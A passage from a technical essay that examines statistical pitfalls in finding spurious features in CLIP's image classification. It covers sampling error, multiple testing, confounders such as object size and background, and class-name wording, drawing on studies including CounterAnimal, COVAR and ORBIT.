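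of its expected value with probability at least $1-\eta$. For 20 top results from 2,000 images and a probability of 95%, this is 33 points. Even for 100 top results it is 15 points. The bound is cautious, so smaller differences may well be real, but the proof alone doesn't guarantee their direction.

### Sampling error in small groups

A gap calculated from a few images is imprecise even if every image is marked correctly. CLIP's accuracy on pacifiers without a baby was 30.8% on the validation images, which most likely means 8 correct out of 26. Two of the results after fine-tuning support this count. 96.2% matches 25 of 26 and 91.7% matches 22 of 24, as expected if the 50 images split into 26 without a baby and 24 with one. A third result, 93.1%, matches neither group, so the counts are still only inferred. That result may come from the water bottle images, which were also part of the experiment.

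If CLIP recognised 8 of the 26 pacifiers without a baby, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from about 17% to 50%. (The Wilson interval works better than the textbook formula for small samples.) CLIP apparently recognised all 24 pacifiers with a baby, which gives an interval from 86% to 100%. Combining the two gives a gap of about 46 to 83 points. The gap is clearly large, but the samples are too small to tell whether it is closer to 50 or 80 points.

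The training images allow more precision, depending on how many contain the concept. The standard error of a gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1}+\frac{a_0(1-a_0)}{n_0}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of images with and without the concept. For a class of 1,300 images with an accuracy of about 60%, this gives the following margins:

| Images with the concept | Standard error in points | 95% margin in points |
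|---|---|---|
| 650 | 2.7 | ±5 |
| 130 | 4.5 | ±9 |
| 30 | 9.0 | ±18 |

Whether the smaller published gaps could be due to chance therefore depends on the group sizes, which Yang and colleagues don't report. The 8.4-point gap for pencil sharpeners is more than chance would normally produce if half the pictures include a pencil, but it is within the margin of error if only a tenth do. The pacifier's gap is far outside the margin in either case.

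### The largest of many gaps

These margins apply to a concept chosen in advance. A search picks out the concepts with the largest gaps, and chance has often inflated those gaps.

Suppose none of 500 candidate concepts has any effect on CLIP. Each appears in 30 of the 1,300 images, independently of the others, and CLIP's accuracy is 60%. The true accuracy gap for each concept is then zero, and the measured gap has a standard error of 9 points. The largest of 500 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about three standard deviations above the mean, so the largest measured gap should be near 27 points. An exact calculation gives a similar result. In about half of such searches, at least one concept will have 26 or more of its 30 images classified correctly (87%), compared with 59% of the rest.

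A gap of 27 points is larger than three of the five gaps that Yang and colleagues published. Their gaps may come from much larger groups, but a reader can't tell without the group sizes. Their ranking also covered 1,000 classes. If every class were like the one in this example, the search would make 500,000 comparisons and would probably find a concept with 29 of 30 images right, a gap of 38 points. Real concepts overlap, so there are fewer independent comparisons than names on the list.

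Very rare concepts are more likely to show large gaps by chance. If CLIP recognises 30% of the images in a class, and a concept with no effect appears in five of them, CLIP will get all five right about one time in 400, producing a gap of about 70 points. A search therefore needs a minimum group size. Parent and colleagues required a concept to appear at least ten times in a collection.

Selection also exaggerates real gaps. A concept with a true gap of 20 points is more likely to reach the top of a ranking if its measured gap is 30 points by chance than if it is 10. This may partly explain why the can opener's gap was 45 points on the training images but at most 25 on the validation images, although the number of candidate classes may also have differed.

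The random baseline of Hosseini and colleagues, the largest gap from 16 random rankings of a class's images, measures this effect of selection. The table compares it with the largest gaps that SpurLens found for real concepts, in percentage points averaged over classes:

| Model | HardImageNet, real concepts | HardImageNet, random | 100 ImageNet classes, real concepts | 100 ImageNet classes, random |
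|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 17.7 | 9.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 8.3 |

For Llama 3.2 and LLaVA 1.6, the real concepts have gaps nearly twice as large as the random ones. For Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, the difference is only 0.6 points, so most of the gap there could come from picking the largest of many. The baseline may also be too low, because SpurLens starts with 32 candidates per class. If more than 16 survive its filters, it picks the largest gap from more candidates than the baseline does. Even where the averages differ clearly, they don't show which individual concepts have a gap larger than chance would produce.

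### Separating real gaps from chance

The simplest remedy is to search for gaps in one set of images and measure them in another. For ImageNet, one could rank the concepts using half of the training images and recalculate the top gaps on the other half. Gaps that arose by chance will then be close to zero on average, and real gaps will no longer be inflated by the selection. The validation set alone is too small for this unless the concept is common.

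The pacifier result passes this test. Yang and colleagues identified the baby feature using the training images, where the accuracy gap was 62 points, and the gap was 69 points on the validation images. Parent and colleagues' comparison of FairFace with UTKFace is similar. If the directions of the differences were random, the chance that at least 14 of 15 would agree across the two datasets would be about 1 in 2,000. The true chance is somewhat higher because the differences aren't independent. For example, the 15 include both "smiling" and "smiling woman".

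New images don't help with detector errors. A detector that misses concepts in dark images will miss them in the second set too, so the false gap of 14 points will appear again.

Confidence intervals help show which gaps come from small groups, and ranking concepts by the lower end of the interval instead of by the gap moves the least certain ones down. But an ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for the number of concepts tested. For the chance finding with 26 of 30 images right, the interval runs from about 11 to 36 points, so it excludes zero even though the concept has no effect. Parent and colleagues keep concepts whose 95% interval excludes zero, and they don't mention correcting for the number tested.

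A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. It keeps the concept marks fixed, shuffles CLIP's right and wrong answers among the images of the class, and recalculates the gap, perhaps 10,000 times. For the pacifier's validation images, the probability can be calculated exactly. If 18 errors were assigned at random among the 50 images, the probability that all 18 would fall among the 26 images without a baby is about 1 in 12 million.

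The same shuffles can also correct for testing many concepts. Each shuffle gives a new gap for every concept, and only the largest is recorded. A concept passes if its real gap is larger than 95% of these recorded values. This accounts for overlapping concepts such as "baby" and "face", because the images keep their concept marks in every shuffle and the gaps for those concepts therefore rise and fall together. Dividing each gap by its standard error first is better, since otherwise the rarest concepts will set the threshold for all the others.

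A simpler method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 500 concepts and a rate of 5%, a concept passes only if its result would occur by chance at most once in 10,000 times. Under the example's assumptions, at least 26 correct images out of 30 would occur by chance about 15 times in 10,000, so a concept with 26 fails and would need 28 to pass.

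This correction can be too strict for a large search. With 500,000 comparisons, the threshold is 1 in 10 million, and a concept in 30 images can't reach it even if CLIP gets all 30 right. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $M$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than $iq/M$, where $i$ is its place in the order, and keeps everything up to that point. If the tests are independent, this limits the expected share of false findings on the list to $q$. That suits a search whose results a person will review, since a reviewer can tolerate one false suspect in ten. If a concept is too rare to pass either test, the only real solution is to collect more images that contain it.

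## Real gaps with another cause in the image

Even if the detector makes no mistakes and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, an accuracy gap can still come from something other than the concept. For example, people who photograph an eraser in someone's hand may tend to hold the camera closer, and CLIP may do better because the eraser is larger in the image.

Here is an invented class of 1,000 images in which the hand makes no difference at all:

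| | Close-ups | Other images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hand | 90% of 320 right | 40% of 80 right | 80% of 400 right |
| Without a hand | 90% of 120 right | 40% of 480 right | 50% of 600 right |

CLIP gets 90% of the close-ups right and 40% of the other images, whether or not they show a hand. Close-ups make up 80% of the images with a hand and 20% of those without, so the accuracy gap for "hand" is 30 points. The gap would pass a permutation test and appear again in new images, because it's a real difference between the two groups.

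If the concept has no effect and the confounder is a single yes-or-no factor, the gap is

$$\delta=(q_1-q_0)(b_1-b_0),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of close-ups among images with and without a hand, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ are CLIP's accuracies on close-ups and on other images. In the example this is $0.6\times 0.5=0.3$. Neither difference can be larger than 1, so each must be at least as large as the gap.

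A quick test of whether a confounder is plausible is to calculate how much more common it would have to be in pictures with the suspected spurious feature. To produce the pacifier's gap of 62 points, a factor that raised accuracy by 80 points would have to be 78 points more common in pictures with a baby. Few things in a photograph are likely to have so large an effect and be so much more common, although several factors together might produce the gap. For the pencil sharpener's gap of 8 points, a factor that raised accuracy by 28 points would only have to be 30 points more common in pictures with a pencil.

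### Comparing images of the same kind

The usual remedy is stratification, which means comparing images with and without the concept only within groups (strata) that are alike in the suspected confounder. One then averages the differences, weighting each stratum by its share of all the images:

$$\delta_{\text{adjusted}}=\sum_z P(z)\,\big[\mathrm{acc}(s=1,z)-\mathrm{acc}(s=0,z)\big].$$

In the example, 44% of the images are close-ups and 56% are not. The difference is zero in both strata, so the adjusted gap is also zero.

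The adjusted gap equals the concept's average effect only if, within each stratum, images with and without the concept are alike in everything else that affects accuracy. If images with a hand are better lit and nobody recorded the lighting, the adjusted gap will still be too large.

Errors in recording the confounder also leave part of the false gap in place. Suppose someone labels the 1,000 images as close-ups or not and gets 10% of each kind wrong. Some of the images labeled as close-ups are then distant shots, and these mislabeled images are much more common among the images without a hand. After adjustment, the gap is still 14 points, nearly half of the original 30.

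Stratification also requires images with and without the concept in every stratum. If every close-up shows a hand, there are no close-ups without a hand to compare them with. This problem gets worse as the number of factors grows. Five yes-or-no factors give 32 strata, so an ImageNet class with 1,300 images has about 41 per stratum on average. If a tenth of the images show the concept, only about four of those 41 do.

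Another difficulty is that the concept can itself change the factor. A hand holding an eraser covers part of it, which probably makes the eraser harder to recognise. Comparing only images where the same amount of the eraser is visible removes this part of the hand's effect. This comparison is appropriate for testing whether CLIP uses the hand as a clue, but not for estimating how much accuracy would change if people kept their hands out of the picture.

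### When a confounder hides a real effect

A confounder can also make a real effect disappear. Suppose a hand does help CLIP, raising its accuracy by 20 points in close-ups and in other images alike. But this time the pictures with a hand show people writing at desks, mostly from a distance, while the pictures without one are mostly close-ups from shops:

| | Close-ups | Other images | All images |
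|---|---|---|---|
| With a hand | 90% of 100 right | 50% of 300 right | 60% of 400 right |
| Without a hand | 70% of 450 right | 30% of 150 right | 60% of 600 right |

The accuracy gap for "hand" is zero, so ranking concepts by gap would put it far down the list, where nobody would look at it, even though CLIP relies on it. People would at least check false gaps at the top of the list. To find hidden effects like this one, they would have to adjust every gap for the main confounders before ranking the concepts, which requires labels for those confounders in all the images.

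### Photographs by blind and low-vision users

When there are too many factors for separate strata, researchers often use regression, which estimates all the effects at once. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) covers 25 CLIP models, whose zero-shot accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on photographs by blind and low-vision people than on pictures from the web. The researchers used regression to estimate how much different faults in the photographs contributed to this gap.

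They used two collections. ORBIT consists of phone videos that 67 blind or low-vision people made of their own belongings. VizWiz-Classification has 8,900 photographs that people took with an app for getting help with visual questions. Both come with labels for problems such as blur, unusual viewpoint, occlusion (something covering part of the object) and bad lighting. These problems often occur together, so a simple comparison of blurred and sharp images would mix the effect of blur with the effects of the other problems.

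For ORBIT, the regression has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})}=\alpha_1+\beta_1\cdot X+\alpha_2 D+\beta_2\cdot DX.$$

$X$ is a list of ones and zeros for the problems present in the image. $D$ is 1 if the object is one that only blind or low-vision people use, such as a guide cane. The last term allows a problem to have a different effect on such objects. Because the coefficients are hard to interpret, Massiceti and colleagues converted them into average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with the other listed factors held constant:

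| Problem | ORBIT | VizWiz-Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Viewpoint | −9 | −8 |
| Occlusion | −9 | −14 |
| Lighting | −23 | −8 |

Accuracy was also 29 points lower for objects like guide canes than for ordinary ones. The regression holds the listed problems constant, so blurred or badly lit pictures of guide canes can't explain the difference. This difference is like an adjusted accuracy gap, and one could calculate the same kind of gap for erasers by letting $D$ mark the images with a hand and $X$ list close-ups, blur and lighting.

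ORBIT also provides a real case much like the invented close-ups. Bad framing, where part of the object is outside the picture, seemed to raise accuracy. Massiceti and colleagues explain that people were told to start each video close to the object and then move away, so the badly framed images were mostly close-ups, which are easier. The regression didn't control for distance. In VizWiz-Classification, where framing problems also occur at greater distances, bad framing lowered accuracy.

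The other estimates may have similar problems. Apart from $D$, the regression has no variable for which object is in the picture, so if people's blurriest videos show their most unusual belongings, the estimate for blur will be too large. That might be one reason blur lowers accuracy by 11 points in one collection and 1 in the other. The regression also treats images as independent, although many ORBIT images are frames from the same video. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

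The study also gives some evidence that CLIP and OWL-ViT, the detector from the ImageNet search, do poorly on the same kinds of objects. On 180 of the photographs, OWL-ViT's average confidence in its correct boxes was 0.084 for ordinary objects and 0.016 for objects that help blind and low-vision people, which CLIP also recognised less well. Assuming a perfect detector is therefore optimistic.

### CounterAnimal: the same animals on different backgrounds

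Confounding is also the main issue in a dispute about backgrounds. Wang and colleagues built the CounterAnimal dataset to measure how much CLIP depends on where an animal is. Their best-known example is the polar bear, which ImageNet calls "ice bear". A CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass.

They built the dataset in four steps:

1. Download the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record sightings of wildlife. The animals' names come from ImageNet.
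2. Remove bad photographs by hand, including those in which the animal is largely hidden or doesn't fill most of the frame.
3. Label the background of each remaining photograph by hand, choosing from 14 options such as snow, grass, water and sky.
4. Calculate a CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy for each animal on each background. Keep the animals for which it varies by more than 5 points. Photographs on the background with the highest accuracy form the "easy" set, and those on the background with the lowest form the "hard" set.

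The resulting dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model used to choose the backgrounds, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, has an average accuracy of 67% on the easy set and 37% on the hard set.

Choosing the best and worst of several backgrounds exaggerates the gap for the model used to choose them. But the smallest gap among the 45 animals is 10 points, while a difference of 5 points could easily be chance with 100 photographs on each of two backgrounds. Other models also have gaps on the same photographs. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores 69% on the "easy" backgrounds and 46% on the hard ones, and its larger ViT-L/14 scores 85% and 70%. The gap reverses for a few animals. ViT-B/32 recognises 77% of hyenas on grass, their "easy" background, and 80% on roads. The polar bear gap, the most striking example, is much smaller for ViT-B/32, which recognises 100%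 of the bears on snow and 94% of those on grass.

Chance therefore explains little of the average gap, but the photographs may differ in more than the background. Excluding hidden and small animals removes two obvious confounders, but others remain. The easy background for flamingos is water and the hard one is sky, so many of the hard photographs probably show flamingos in flight. For vultures, the sky is the easy background. The model that chose the backgrounds recognises 88% of vultures against the sky and 42% of those in trees, where they perch with folded wings.

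The arctic fox is an even clearer case. Its easy background is snow (67%) and its hard one is grass (26%). Arctic foxes are white in winter and mostly brown or grey in summer, so a fox on grass usually looks quite different from a fox on snow. The ptarmigan, a bird that also turns white in winter, has the same two backgrounds and a gap of 29 points. CLIP could produce both gaps without using the background.

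Wang and colleagues also searched web image collections for these animals and counted how many were on snow and how many on grass. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass, which fits their explanation that CLIP learns to associate the animal with its usual background. But they found 23 arctic foxes on snow and 26 on grass, and 13 ptarmigans on snow and 15 on grass. These samples are small, but they suggest that something other than the background makes those two animals harder to recognise on grass.

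A ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet's labels has a gap of 15 points on CounterAnimal, compared with 24 for OpenAI's CLIP model with the same architecture. Wang and colleagues conclude that the dataset captures spurious features specific to CLIP. That may be right about the 8 or 9 extra points, but they chose the backgrounds using a CLIP model's errors, which puts CLIP models at a disadvantage. The gaps alone don't show whether the other 15 points arise because the hard photographs are harder for any model or because ImageNet-trained networks also learned to use these backgrounds.

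### What CLIP attends to when it is wrong

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi argue in *Concept Regions Matter* (CVPR 2026) that backgrounds cause few of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal. They sorted the errors by which part of the image had led to the wrong answer.

Their method starts from the small square patches into which a ViT divides an image, each of which has its own vector. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the patches into seven groups with similar vectors, which tend to correspond to things like the animal, the water or the sky. The method then stops the model from drawing on one group at a time. If $s$ is the similarity between the image and a class description, and $s_k$ is the similarity with group $k$ blocked, the importance of the group is

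$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}.$$

Colouring each patch by its group's importance gives a saliency map. These maps seem to find regions that matter. The researchers replaced the most important half of each ImageNet image with noise, step by step. CLIP's accuracy, averaged over the steps, was 18% with their ranking of the pixels and 34% with Grad-CAM's. A lower figure is better because it means the ranking put the pixels CLIP relied on first.

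For each misclassified image, they made a map for the class CLIP had wrongly chosen and used another model, GroundedSAM, to outline the foreground. If the map overlapped mainly with the background, they called the error background-driven. Otherwise, they gave GPT-4o the names of the right and wrong classes and asked whether the two look alike. If it answered yes, they called the error fine-grained confusion, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah.

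CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background-driven share was almost the same on both sets, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Fine-grained confusion accounted for 60.4% across both sets. The last three percentages must be shares of the errors, because 60.4% is higher than the error rate on either set.

Background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they are about 70% more common in the hard set. But this 1.4-point difference is only about a tenth of the 14.5-point accuracy gap. If the sorting is right, something other than the background causes most of the gap.

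### Errors caused by a missing background

A saliency map can only highlight what is in the image, which weakens this argument. Suppose, with invented scores, that a polar bear on snow has a similarity of 0.27 to "polar bear" and 0.24 to "brown bear", and that the snow contributes 0.04 of the 0.27. CLIP classifies the image correctly. If the same bear is on grass, its similarity to "polar bear" drops to 0.23, so CLIP predicts "brown bear". The map for "brown bear" highlights the bear, and GPT-4o's output is that the two animals look alike. The error counts as fine-grained confusion, although the missing snow caused it.

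Background reliance and fine-grained confusion can therefore both contribute to the same error. A helpful background makes the most difference when two classes look alike, so losing it will often lead the model to confuse them. In errors that the method labels as background-driven, by contrast, the background present in the image suggests a wrong class, as when water around an animal leads to "water snake".

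The researchers prompted GroundedSAM with both the class name and "foreground objects", so that the foreground would include distracting objects such as a bucket. The baby in a picture of a pacifier, or the can in a picture of a can opener, would probably count as foreground too. If CLIP labelled the pacifier picture a bib because of the baby, the method would call the error foreground-driven. The small share of background-driven errors is therefore weak evidence of how often CLIP relies on other objects.

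The measured importance of a region may also depend on which layers it is blocked in. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking the region in every layer of the network, but its supplement describes blocking it only in the last. By the last layer, the patches have already exchanged information, so the bear's patches may carry some information about the snow. Blocking the snow's own patches at that point would underestimate the snow's importance.

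The supplement also reports results for Waterbirds, where changing the background is known to cause errors. On the misclassified birds, the method attributed an average of 16% of the importance to the background, while another method, TextSpan, attributed 4%. The researchers present this as evidence that their method is better at finding background reliance. It may be, but a fourfold difference on the same images also shows that such percentages depend heavily on the method used.

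### New backgrounds for the same objects

The strongest evidence comes from the researchers' own dataset, COVAR. They made its 33,000 images by taking 50 ImageNet images from each of 33 classes and using an image-editing model, Emu2, to put each object on 20 backgrounds, including a beach, a living room and a railway track. Unlike CounterAnimal, COVAR shows the same bear in the same pose on every background, so pose and coat can't be confounders. In a check with 41 people, the edited images scored 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object.

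With the new backgrounds, the accuracy of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 fell by 23.78 points on average. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that live by streams).

These results can be used to check the sorting of errors, because the researchers changed only the background. CLIP misclassified 47.8% of the edited images, so it must have misclassified about 24% of the originals. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of the errors on the edited images and 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet as a whole. If the ImageNet share also holds for these 33 classes, background-driven errors rose from about 2% of the images to about 7%, which accounts for only 5 of the 24 extra points. Fine-grained confusions rose by about 10 points, from 11% to 21% of the images, and other errors rose by about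 9.

So changing the background caused many errors that the method doesn't attribute to the background. Some may come from damage to the objects during editing, but the ratings suggest that this is rare. The figure of 6% to 7% for CounterAnimal therefore probably far underestimates the share of errors that depend on the background, which means that sorting the errors can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. The original interpretation of CounterAnimal is still in doubt, though, because the coats of arctic foxes and the wings of vultures remain confounders.

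COVAR's average drop also reflects more than the loss of a helpful background, because some of the new backgrounds suggest a wrong answer. Across all the objects shown on a railway track, CLIP's most common answers included "bullet train" and "freight car", neither of which is among the 33 classes. Other new backgrounds create combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a great white shark in a living room. The 24-point drop therefore measures the effect of moving an object to an arbitrary place, which is probably larger than the effect of replacing a familiar background with a plain one.

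### Size and viewpoint

The researchers also made 11 further versions of each edited image. These include four in which the object is smaller, two from other viewpoints, and others with the image flipped, rotated, shifted or cropped. In total, COVAR has 396,000 images. Size and viewpoint made the largest difference. The table shows accuracy for several models, with the share of errors that the method labelled as background-driven in brackets:

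| Model | New backgrounds | Other viewpoint | Smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 52.2% (15.6%) | 26.1% (16.8%) | 25.0% (33.9%) |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 57.6% (15.3%) | 27.3% (14.4%) | 31.8% (28.4%) |
| CLIP trained on DFN-5B, ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2% (15.9%) | 36.7% (16.8%) | 39.3% (30.4%) |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% (20.3%) | 30.5% (24.8%) | 36.4% (39.3%) |
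| SigLIP 2, ViT-SO/14, 224 pixels | 63.3% (25.3%) | 34.1% (27.0%) | 36.9% (42.3%) |

SigLIP 2 is a family of contrastive vision-language models that Google released in 2025. Its larger versions are more accurate than OpenAI's 2021 models, but their accuracy still drops by more than 25 points when the object is smaller. On the smaller objects, the ViT-SO/14 version made background-driven errors on about 27% of all images, compared with 25% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 18% for the model trained on DFN-5B, a heavily filtered collection of image-text pairs. The DFN-5B model also had one of the smallest gaps on CounterAnimal, which is further evidence that careful filtering of the training data helps.

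These results show that object size could be a strong confounder. If making the object smaller is enough to halve the accuracy, any concept that tends to appear in close-ups can have a large accuracy gap. Cropping the edited images, which makes the object larger, raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 52.2% to 54.8%. The drop for viewpoint is less certain, because a model generated the new views from a single picture and the 41 people rated only the images with new backgrounds. Some of the generated views may be bad pictures of the object.

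An object's size also changes how much the background matters. The researchers shrank each object by extending the scene around it, and the share of errors caused by the background roughly doubled for OpenAI's models. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant near a railway track but called it a freight car when the elephant was smaller. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as shrinking the object did, but hardly changed this share.

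A concept's effect on accuracy may differ between close-ups and other images. For example, a baby's face might have a large effect when the pacifier is small and none when it fills the picture. The adjusted gap averages over both cases, so it's worth reporting the gap for each stratum as well.

### The can opener

The published gap of 45 points for cans in pictures of can openers could involve several of these problems at once. Can openers vary a lot, as Yang and colleagues note. Some are hand-cranked, some are electric and stand on a counter, and some are simple levers with a point. CLIP probably recognises the less common designs less well, as it does guide canes and similar objects. Massiceti and colleagues found that those objects appear in web captions about a sixteenth as often as ordinary objects.

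Design is a confounder if people photograph some kinds of opener with a can more often than others. It would have to be an extreme confounder to explain the whole gap. For example, familiar designs could make up 80% of the pictures with a can and 20% of those without, while CLIP recognised 85% of the familiar openers and 10% of the others. That would give a gap of 45 points even if the can had no effect. A weaker confounder could easily account for part of the gap.

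Yang and colleagues suggest another way design could matter. CLIP can label an unusual opener correctly because there is a can in the picture, even though it doesn't recognise the opener itself. In that case the can has a real effect, but mostly on unusual designs. Labelling the roughly 1,300 training images by design would help distinguish the two explanations. If design is only a confounder, the gap should disappear within each design. If CLIP relies on the can when it doesn't recognise the opener, the gap should be small for familiar designs and large for unusual ones.

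The metal that cans and openers share is harder to control for, because CLIP may be responding to a shiny metal edge wherever it appears. Ordinary photographs can't separate the effect of the can from that of the metal. Nearly every picture of a can shows can-like metal, so stratifying the images by visible metal would leave almost no cans in the stratum without metal. Separating the two effects would take pictures made for the purpose, such as the same opener beside a bare can and beside one with its metal covered.

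## Causes in the class name and the label

Zero-shot classification compares an image with class names, so an error can come from the name or the image. If the name is badly chosen, CLIP can misclassify an object that its image encoder represents well.

The effect can be very large. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, tested OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on the same images with different class names:

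| Name | Accuracy | Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% |
| notebook, notebook computer | 16% | notebook computer | 66% |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% |
| coffeemaker | 48% | coffeepot | 84% |

The first three replacements come from a list of class names that OpenAI wrote for CLIP, and the last two are the researchers' own improvements on that list. ImageNet uses "sorrel" for a colour of horse, but the word more often refers to a plant. Replacing "coffeemaker" also raised the accuracy for espresso machines from 50% to 72%, although their name stayed the same, so a class's images can be misclassified because of a competing class's name.

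In many of CLIP's errors, the correct class ranks high enough that wording can matter. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) reports that CLIP ranked the correct ImageNet class first for 64.2% of the test images and among the top five for 89.4%. The paper attributes some of the near misses to class names. CLIP classified most balloons as airships, and changing the class name to "hot-air balloon" often fixes this. It also classified screws as "metal nail", probably because the word "metal" matched the pictures, since screws are also metal.

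### When the class name contains the suspect

Three of the five suspected spurious features that Yang and colleagues published are named in the class itself: baby pacifier, can opener and pencil sharpener. The vector for "a photo of a baby pacifier" may be close to the vectors for pictures of babies just because the text contains the word "baby". A baby in the picture would then raise the score even if CLIP had not learned that babies and pacifiers appear together.

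Yang and colleagues neither discuss nor test this inference, but it fits the classes that CLIP confused with the correct ones. "Water bottle" doesn't contain "baby" and "letter opener" doesn't contain "can", so a match with the word helps only the correct class. These two gaps are the largest. CLIP confuses pencil sharpeners with "pencil case", which also contains "pencil", so a pencil in the picture should raise both scores. This gap is the smallest of the five. However, three hand-picked classes can't establish a pattern, and this explanation doesn't cover the gaps for erasers and whistles, whose names don't mention a hand or a ring.

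Research on compound nouns gives the idea some support. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?* (Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on 400 of them, such as "lab coat". For each, CLIP had to choose between a picture of the compound and pictures of its two parts, in this case a lab and a coat. It chose correctly for 78% of the compounds, compared with 96% for people and 33% for random guessing. For the other 22%, CLIP gave a higher score to a picture of one of the parts, which is like ranking a can above a can opener for the text "a photo of a can opener".

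Kumar and colleagues report that most of the mistakes involved compounds where one noun describes the other but isn't itself visible, such as "coffee grain". "Can opener" is another. But they compared numbers of mistakes, not error rates. This group contains 199 of the 400 compounds, so it would have had the most mistakes even if CLIP's error rate were the same for every kind.

CLIP is sensitive to the order of the nouns. Reversing them, as in "coat lab", lowered its accuracy to 41%. A model that responded only to which words were present would have been equally accurate with either order.

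With longer descriptions, CLIP comes close to ignoring word order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) found that models like CLIP had little or no preference for correctly ordered captions over scrambled ones. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) had CLIP choose between a caption such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. On three sets of artificial images, CLIP was right 50% to 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

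They then trained linear classifiers to read each object's colour from a single vector. The classifiers were at least 99% accurate on new text vectors and at least 95% accurate on new image vectors. Both vectors therefore record which colour belongs to which object, but the comparison between them makes little use of this information. Something similar could happen with "baby pacifier". The text vector may well record that "baby" only describes the pacifier, but a picture of a baby could still match it.

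### Two thirds of the false matches came from names

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for false matches, meaning images that score highly for the name of a class they don't belong to. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image vector as a sum of a few components. Here it had 30,000 components to choose from and used at most 64 per image. Many components respond to something that a person can name.
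2. For about 200 images of each ImageNet class, estimate how much each component adds to the similarity with the class name. Record the average and the standard deviation.
3. Find images from other classes that score nearly as high for this name as the class's own images do, or higher.
4. Flag any component that contributes far more to these scores than it does for the class's own images. The cut-off is three standard deviations above the average, and the component must be active in at least ten of the images.
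5. Have a person look at the flagged components and identify the cause.

The search covered a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder and found 232 failures. The researchers then tested whether a fuller class name helped. They used ImageNet's whole label with its synonyms, such as "can opener, tin opener", instead of only the first term. The last column shows the change in AUROC, which here is the chance that a random image of the class scores higher than a random false match, with its standard error:

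| Cause | Failures | Change with a fuller name |
|---|---|---|
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.060 ± 0.020 |
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.135 ± 0.028 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.001 ± 0.011 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.068 ± 0.038 |

Fuller class names clearly helped with ambiguous words and, to a lesser extent, with compounds, but made no measurable difference to spurious correlations. The result for text in the image is too uncertain to interpret.

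Names caused 154 of the 232 failures (66%), but their share of accuracy gaps may differ, because Dreyer and colleagues examined images without the object, while accuracy gaps are measured on images that contain it. A false match also doesn't always lead to a wrong classification, since the image's own class may score higher.

The choice of class names also affects the count. Two of the researchers' examples are ImageNet's original names "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and "Egyptian cat". OpenAI's list, which is copied in Hugging Face's *zero shot metadata*, uses "crane bird", "construction crane" and "Egyptian Mau". Searching with OpenAI's names should therefore involve fewer ambiguous words, but the list still contains compounds like "can opener".

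OpenAI's list of class names uses "sunglasses" for two ImageNet classes and "missile" for two others. CLIP gives classes with identical names the same score, so it can't tell them apart. If the software always picks the first of two equal scores, the second class has zero accuracy whatever else is in the picture, and no concept can show a gap for that class.

### Renaming the class as a test

Because fuller names helped with names and not with spurious correlations, renaming a class can help distinguish the two causes. The images and the model stay the same, so any change in the gap must come from the wording. For the pacifier, the test could go as follows:

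1. Sort the images of the class into those with and without a baby, and keep these groups fixed throughout.
2. Write several names that mean the same but leave out the suspect, such as "pacifier" and "soother". Avoid "dummy", which has other meanings.
3. Add a few control names that keep "baby" and change something else, such as "baby's pacifier". These show how much the gap varies with any rewording.
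4. Replace the name of this one class. Leave the other 999 names and the prompt templates as they are.
5. For each name, calculate the accuracy and the average similarity score in both groups.
6. Run each name on pictures of babies without pacifiers as well. If many of them match "baby pacifier" but few match "pacifier", the word "baby" is attracting them.

The fifth step includes the scores because accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose that "water bottle" scores 0.25 on every image, and that the pacifier class has these invented average scores:

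| Name | With a baby | Without a baby | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baby pacifier" | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| "pacifier", if the word "baby" was the cause | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
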